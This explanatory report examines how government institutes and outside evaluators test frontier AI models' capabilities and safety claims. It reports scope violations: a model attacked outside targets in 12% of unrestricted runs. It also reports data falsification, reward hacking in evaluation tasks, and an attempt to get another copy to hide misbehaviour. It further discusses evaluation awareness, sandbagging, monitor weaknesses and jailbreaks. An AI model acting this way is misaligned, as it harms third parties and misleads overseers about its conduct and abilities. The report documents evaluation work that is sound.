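When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Allowing only for chance variation, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated replies. AISI found that Astra behaved this way more often than previous OpenAI models.

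The drop to 2 in 500 supports OpenAI's claim that Astra respects explicit restrictions, though not perfectly. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such agents would still expect about 40 attacks, although few real tasks are as tempting as AISI's. The 12% result contradicts OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope, at least in this setting, because a hacking exercise obviously doesn't authorise attacks on strangers, even when no written rule forbids them.

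OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In another hacking test, OpenAI put forbidden targets near some of the hardest problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models repeat 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and an automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

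OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because they put Astra in different situations. OpenAI planted two targets inside the test environment, while AISI offered what looked like the open internet. A model might learn to behave well in one situation and still misbehave in another. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that a rate of zero in its test doesn't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere, and on 9 September it expanded its discussion of such limitations.

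Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested. In AISI's simulation it often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked outsiders only when it had worked out that they were not real, the result would be much less worrying. But other companies' models have wrongly dismissed parts of a real environment as simulated and then done real harm, so this explanation is not entirely reassuring. OpenAI's favourable results are open to the same doubt, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

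Some of AISI's findings were more favorable to OpenAI. It found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to, and Astra rarely refused to help with such research. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, reported that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days to test the model and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

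AISI's findings were also consistent with OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models because its chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can do the task without writing that reasoning out.

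OpenAI deserves some credit for putting AISI's unfavourable findings in its own system card, but the launch also drew criticism. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, Gooding found something "unintentionally comical" in how OpenAI's announcement compared Astra with its predecessor.

### Safeguards

In 2025, testers from both governments attacked the protections on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found flaws in both companies' systems. That September, AISI described its part as an ongoing voluntary collaboration, so the work can't be classified simply as testing before or after a particular release. The testers aimed to strengthen the safeguards rather than to judge a particular statement about them, but their findings limit how broadly anyone can claim that the protections were robust.

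A finding of this kind goes out of date quickly. If a company repairs a flaw that a tester reported, the report no longer describes the product, and the safeguards are better than before the test. An outsider who reads only that government testers broke the safeguards could trust the company too little, but reading only about the repair might lead to too much trust, since the testers may have missed other flaws.

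Developers have also learned to word their claims carefully. In the Astra card, OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so it aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort. A tester has to measure how much work it took to find a jailbreak, because finding one doesn't alone refute the claim.

In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". Automation reduces the human effort an attacker needs, so a company that measures its defences in hours of human work may overestimate them. Anthropic used this measure when it cited the hours that outsiders had spent testing Fable 5. AISI's technique predates Fable 5's safeguards and doesn't show that they would have failed.

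OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private organisations also tried to break the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. These testers had useful access, including feedback on which layer of the defences had blocked them. But OpenAI chose the testers and wrote the criteria, so a government test of the same safeguards would be stronger evidence.

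### Confirmed, narrowed or contradicted?

The table sets each claim beside the published government evidence.

| Claim | Government test | Before or after release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in real software | AISI's published tests did not measure this | – | Not addressed |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber skills | AISI: 73% on expert challenges; finished a 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | Early version before the limited release, newer version after it | Confirmed for carrying out attacks; not addressed for finding flaws in real software |
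| Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release | AISI: can attack weakly defended networks; unknown for well-defended ones | As above | Narrowed |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards worked | AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Maynard | Probably before | Not addressed |
| Astra reached the Critical cyber level | AISI's published simulation did not measure this; the results of the US review are secret | Before | Not addressed in public |
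| Astra respects explicit restrictions | AISI: attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs | Before | Largely confirmed |
| Astra stays within its authorised scope | AISI: attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs | Before | Contradicted in this setting |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards were robust in 2025 | AISI and CAISI found flaws in both | Ongoing | Narrowed |

In these cases, government tests have not shown that any model was less capable than its developer claimed. They have done more to weaken claims about safety. One likely reason is that developers seldom announce an ability they haven't seen, whereas a claim that a model is safe covers many situations nobody has tried. A single bad result can refute such a claim, as with Astra.

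Some checks also raised alarm. AISI's second round of testing showed Mythos Preview to be more dangerous than the first had, and the Astra simulation revealed conduct that OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI began releasing Astra the day it published AISI's findings, so they had little visible effect on the release.

The table is a selected sample that omits most results, since AISI and CAISI had each completed dozens of evaluations by May 2026. All the cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI, although AISI also tests Google DeepMind's models. The table also leaves out tests of Chinese open-weight models, which required no company's permission, and Mythos 5.1, which AISI could not test before its release. None of the cases tested Anthropic's uncertain claim that Mythos 5 falls below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

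The published cases may overstate or understate how often testers learn something new. An institute has little reason to write about a test that found nothing surprising. But if a tester finds a serious flaw and the developer quietly repairs it before launch, the public may never hear of it, so the most valuable checks could be missing. Results that would help attackers also stay secret. The table shows what government tests can reveal, but it isn't a sound basis for estimating how often developers' claims are wrong.

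## What remains unverified after a government test?

A government test measures one version of a model on a few dangerous skills. Developers make claims about much more than that, and the evidence for many of them is in company records, so officials would not find it by questioning the model. In 2026 private evaluators began to examine some of those records, and their experience gives a fair idea of what a government could learn by doing the same.

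### Models that never reach the testers

The testing agreements and Executive Order 14409 are both written for models that developers plan to release. The published terms give a company no reason to submit a model it builds only for its own staff.

Anthropic had several unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has tested them. The non-profit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speed-up came from internal models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

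An internal model can do harm even if customers never see it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent there could in principle sabotage research or copy a model's parameters to an outside computer. Internal models also change estimates of how fast AI is advancing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models' scores rule out treating Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, a reading that public models alone would allow.

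One remedy is to review companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered to let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. A government that copied the idea would also need a list of each company's training runs, because otherwise a company could leave a model out of the review.

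### Changes between the test and the release

Developers may keep training a model and adjusting its filters while outsiders test it. AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview, for example, seem to have come from an early copy. Developers can address this by giving testers the finished model, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails.

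Testing safeguards before launch doesn't help if they change afterward. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap. A government that had tested the classifiers before the gap opened would have had no reason to doubt them, since the company itself didn't know about the problem.

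A developer could give testers a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters and show at launch that its servers run a model with the same hash. However, even the smallest edit changes the hash completely, so officials couldn't tell from a mismatch whether the change was important. The hash also wouldn't cover filters that run as separate programs. Repeating a small part of the test on the public product every few weeks would catch more changes.

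### Subjects that governments do not test

Government testing focuses on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, where security agencies have expertise and where a bad result calls for action. Developers also make claims about general intelligence, economic value and future progress, which these tests barely check. Testers can't check whether a company has reached a milestone it hasn't defined, as Brockman's remarks about AGI showed.

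The economic value of a model depends on what people do with it, so officials would need sales figures and workplace studies to check it. Users' own estimates are a poor substitute. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had about doubled and considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

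Claims about future progress are even harder to verify, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Specialists have recently made large forecasting errors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Three months earlier, even the group's most bullish forecaster had put the chance of such a pace below 4%, according to Globaia, a site that charts data on AI.

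### Claims about automated AI research

Governments have a particular reason to care about claims that AI now does AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, calls the trend "a potential source of major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were. Testing finished models does little to verify these claims. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup takes direct evidence from inside companies.

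In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and level 4, "leads", as AI doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached at least level 3 in more than 90% of the work, including the 26% it led, and level 5 in none of it.

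Anthropic's method relied heavily on Claude. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and Slack messages from July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

Anthropic compared these ratings with those of its employees. Globaia reports that Claude and the employees chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time. So Claude was not an obviously bad judge, but the levels are rather vague. An error of one level can also change the headline figure substantially, because roughly two-thirds of the work is at level 3, just below "leads". If Claude rated a quarter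 of the work it placed at level 4 one level too high, and made no errors in the other direction, the true figure would be under 20%.

Even if the 26% figure is correct, it does not measure how much faster the research goes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimates of its employees' productivity, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Claude could lead many such tasks without speeding up the development of the next model.

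In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about what the system can do, whereas Anthropic's is about how the work gets done. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

To check Anthropic's figure, a government would need the underlying work records and the rules for choosing the 15,000 tasks. Its staff could rate a random sample instead of reading every task. If they rated 400 tasks without seeing Claude's answers and also got 26%, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 31%, assuming every task counts equally. They should also rate tasks from earlier months in the same way, because part of the rise since February could come from better record-keeping.

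To check OpenAI's claim, officials would need a full list of the tasks the company gave the system, including those it failed. They would also need logs of every human intervention and a fair estimate of how long each task would take a researcher. If employees picked the tasks after seeing which ones the system could do, a high success rate would be very weak evidence. It would be better for government scientists to set new tasks and watch the system attempt them.

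In February Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from automated research as low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report drew on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and much of this evidence was unpublished. In May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the low rating. It found that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

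From August to October, METR had much closer access to the evidence. It saw scores for unreleased models, computing data, internal surveys, figures on code and spending, and records of which employees had contributed to progress. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's report at length. An official checking a claim about research automation could start by seeking the same kinds of evidence.

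METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The clearest public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

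The estimate may be unreliable. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Globaia reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. That could mean Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals, or that the rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks.

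Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it in confidence to a government, which won't use it to train a competing model.

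### Computing power and the security of model weights

Testers can't tell from a model's answers how much computing power went into training it. Officials judging a company's lead need to know this, because a rival may copy a clever method within months but can't quickly build a data centre. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up only because it had the company's internal figures.

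How a company uses its computing power also indicates its priorities. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety, and about 12% of the portion that AI agents used for their own research. Reuters reported that the company considered these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. But one week is a small sample, and a company could choose a favorable one. According to Globaia, Anthropic planned a separate check of how it divides its computing power but dropped it before METR reached any conclusions. A government could compare a full year of usage logs with chip purchases and electricity bills.

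Testing a model also can't confirm a company's claim that the model's weights (its parameters) are safe from theft. Officials would have to inspect the company's systems or try to break into them. This is a serious gap for a country estimating its rivals' strength, since whoever steals the weights gets the model without the cost of training it.

Anthropic has published figures on a monitor that checks every action its agents try to take before they carry it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or at least 21,000. The figures don't include any actions it should have blocked but didn't. Earlier, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

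### Models that recognise a test

Astra may have recognised AISI's simulation as a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may lead a model to behave better than usual or deliberately perform below its ability. Either would make the result unreliable, and testers may be unable to tell whether a failure was deliberate.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives two reasons for judging that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. An automated review of the model's written reasoning supported this judgment, though it also found many cases of cheating, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The first reason depends on the model writing down what it is doing, which OpenAI admits Astra does less than earlier models. The second depends on the developer's honesty.

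GPT-5.6 Sol gave more cause for concern. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the model and found that it reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. None of this establishes that Sol deliberately hid an ability.

Deliberate failure would weaken a test as much as the small budget did in the Larch example. If a model deliberately failed half the tests it could pass, the detection rate would drop from 80% to 40%, and a failure would again lower the analyst's estimate only a little. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model recognised it every time.

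METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Other evidence would help distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour. OpenAI has avoided training its models on their written reasoning, so they have had less pressure to conceal their intentions. An evaluator with access to the training records could confirm that OpenAI avoided this training. Evaluators could also compare a model's conduct in tests with logs of its ordinary work. METR thinks such checks are impossible in a normal test before release.

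### The ceiling of the tests

Sometimes a test is too easy for the model, or the model finds a way around it. Both happened when METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate a time horizon like AISI's, but for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time rather than 80%.

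Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In some tasks, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the secret tests would check. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
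|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. But counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

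METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's word.

Governments could meet the same problem, since AISI's narrow cyber tasks are already too easy for the best models. New tasks would help, but they are expensive. To measure how long a task takes people, testers have to pay at least one skilled person to do it, which means five weeks of work for a 200-hour task. A model may then solve the task soon after testers finish building it. Better-sealed test environments would reduce cheating, though a model may find a hole that the testers overlooked. Evaluators could rely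 less on artificial tasks if they could watch what models do in a company's real work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic began doing so on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

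Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing that information. These terms are better than those of the earlier study of Anthropic's research, which let the company remove anything non-public, and those of the Sol evaluation, which gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight.

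Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator at the top level. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is at this level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

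OpenAI's progress is less visible. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise was useful, but its scope was much narrower than that of a permanent team with an employee's access, since it covered only one system for three weeks.

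Embedded evaluators could help with most of the gaps that come from missing records. They can see unreleased models, compare the version that outsiders tested with the one on sale, and read logs of what AI agents did when nobody was testing them. But they can't check everything. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's staff have no general access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, because the company fears leaks by evaluators who may also work with its competitors.

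Some specialists doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving many things unreviewed. He would still rather have the scheme than not, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

The reviewers' independence is also in question, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Like AISI, METR therefore depends on the companies' willingness to give it access.

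Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But METR's employees are there by invitation, without the legal powers that bank examiners have as staff of a public authority. A government could ask to place its own staff in the same office. They could then read the material that Anthropic removes from public reports and directly warn the officials who would have to act.

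### Audits under state law

US states can require disclosures that companies now make by choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement covers even models that nobody plans to release, but the companies write the summaries themselves, and the act as signed did not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

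This kind of audit mainly establishes whether a company followed the law and its own procedures. It could confirm that a promised test took place without showing that the model is as capable, or as safe, as the company claims. It would be more useful for factual matters such as computing power and security, where an auditor can compare the company's statements with invoices and logs. Regular sampling of Anthropic's logs might also have exposed its classifier gap in less than eleven months.

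### The security objection to deeper access

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it gives attackers more ways to steal the model. Each outside evaluator is another person whom a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack, and evaluators' computers may be easier targets than the developer's. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

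The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to make this objection more precise. In the study that Google supported, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to produce an "Access–Risk Matrix". It sets six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals, training data or computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

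- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- defeat of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation is over

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity, and the study then proposes protections and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

This helps because the checks need very different kinds of access. An official who wants to verify Anthropic's 26% needs task records and interviews, where the main danger is that someone accidentally reveals research plans. An official looking for a deliberately hidden ability may need the model's parameters, where the main danger is theft. A developer with good reason to withhold the parameters can't use the same reason to refuse the records and interviews. Hurel and colleagues wrote the matrix for private evaluators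 and excluded government regulators, so a ministry would have to adapt it. Governments have secure buildings and cleared staff, but they also attract more determined spies.

The reply to the security objection is that evaluators don't have to take any material away from the company. METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see its material. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Outsiders can also make a company safer, as METR's staff did when they found weaknesses in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. The reply is less convincing for a model's parameters, because a company can't undo a leak of them. Governments could therefore begin with records, logs and interviews, which would let them check the claims about automated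 research and computing power.

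## What happens when an ally loses early access?

Most of the models AISI tests belong to American companies, so the US government can interrupt AISI's work. In June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models for more than two weeks. In September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

### The June directive

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no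 specific details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not restrict access to US citizens, so it disabled both models for every customer. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic might be able to obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners. American customers would then have less reason to complain, and the US government would have less reason to end the restriction quickly.

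Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Rasser writes that it is unclear whether anyone else checked the finding. HSF Kramer says Anthropic gave the US government a preview of the models before release. Parallel Parliament records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos and Fable. Without the details of Amazon's method, outsiders can't tell whether the government testers missed a serious flaw or saw it and thought it minor.

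Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while the company worked with the government on extending access to partners abroad. So foreigners still seem to have needed Washington's approval for Mythos 5, the less restricted model, after the export controls ended.

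The legal basis for the directive was uncertain. HSF Kramer describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. But according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. If the courts agreed, officials would have to rely more on asking companies to cooperate.

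Read literally, the directive also barred AISI's British staff from using the models. AISI had already tested both models, but Maynard later told MPs that its results were only interim. Any follow-up work that needed access to them would have had to wait.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and added that it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI did not get the model. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider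 protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee that had questioned Narayan, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He also wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after that of Mythos 5.1. On 7 September, Byrne complained that his committee had been trying to meet AISI since July, and that AISI had finally offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

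On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

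The evidence that the request was made is therefore fairly strong, although no named source has confirmed it. There is less evidence that it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. Later articles date the request to September, but Anthropic had already restricted the model by 1 September.

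An earlier understanding may explain the decision better. According to ITPro, Anthropic ended the June dispute partly by offering the US government more early access. In August, CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists, though the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The senior official also told Politico that US review came first for "every new frontier model".

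If that was the policy, it is unclear why AISI was able to test Astra before release. OpenAI had submitted Astra for federal review, so perhaps American agencies had finished with it in time. In that case the policy determines who tests first, and AISI can still test before release if the American review ends early enough.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request after Narayan lobbied against it. The next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the US to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. "Retain" was a careful choice, because ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, as The Indian Express noted. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The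 Business Times, reported that spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore didn't show that AISI had received any model it had missed. He based his confidence about future access on "conversations", which are weaker than a written guarantee.

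The evidence that AISI kept its access to OpenAI's models is stronger. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. There is still no public sign that AISI received Mythos 5.1.

### What a delay costs

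How much testing time AISI loses depends on how long the American review takes. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to release it to partners on 1 October and to the public on 20 October.

| When AISI can start | Days before partners get the model | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, alongside US agencies | 30 | 49 |
| 11 September, after a ten-day US review | 20 | 39 |
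| 1 October, after a 30-day US review | 0 | 19 |

A ten-day American review would do little harm here. After a 30-day review, AISI could still run its light automated tests and perhaps some manual ones, but it would have no time for several weeks of expert probing. Real schedules can be much tighter. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a one-week American review beforehand would have left it no time to test the model.

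A late tester also has less influence on safeguards. If AISI finds a weakness a month after release, criminals may already be exploiting it. The delay probably mattered less for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave the model only to approved partners and had deliberately relaxed its safeguards. But those American partners could use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while British organisations could not.

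Britain also lost an independent check on Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1. In his letter, quoted by Mint, De Zoete played this down, writing that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". AISI's work on Astra did give ministers some idea of what the best models could do in September, but it can't show whether Anthropic described its own model accurately. GPT-5.5 had looked as good as Mythos Preview on one AISI range until AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, and models from different companies may also behave differently.

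AISI may have had a partial substitute in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, AISI could learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1. But if Fable 5.1 failed a task, it would be hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the filters had blocked it.

AISI's December results illustrate what Britain gets from its access. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6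 Sol failed every time.

The widely reported time of just over five hours makes GPT-6.2 Astra look faster than it typically was. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought better software around the model or a larger budget could improve the results.

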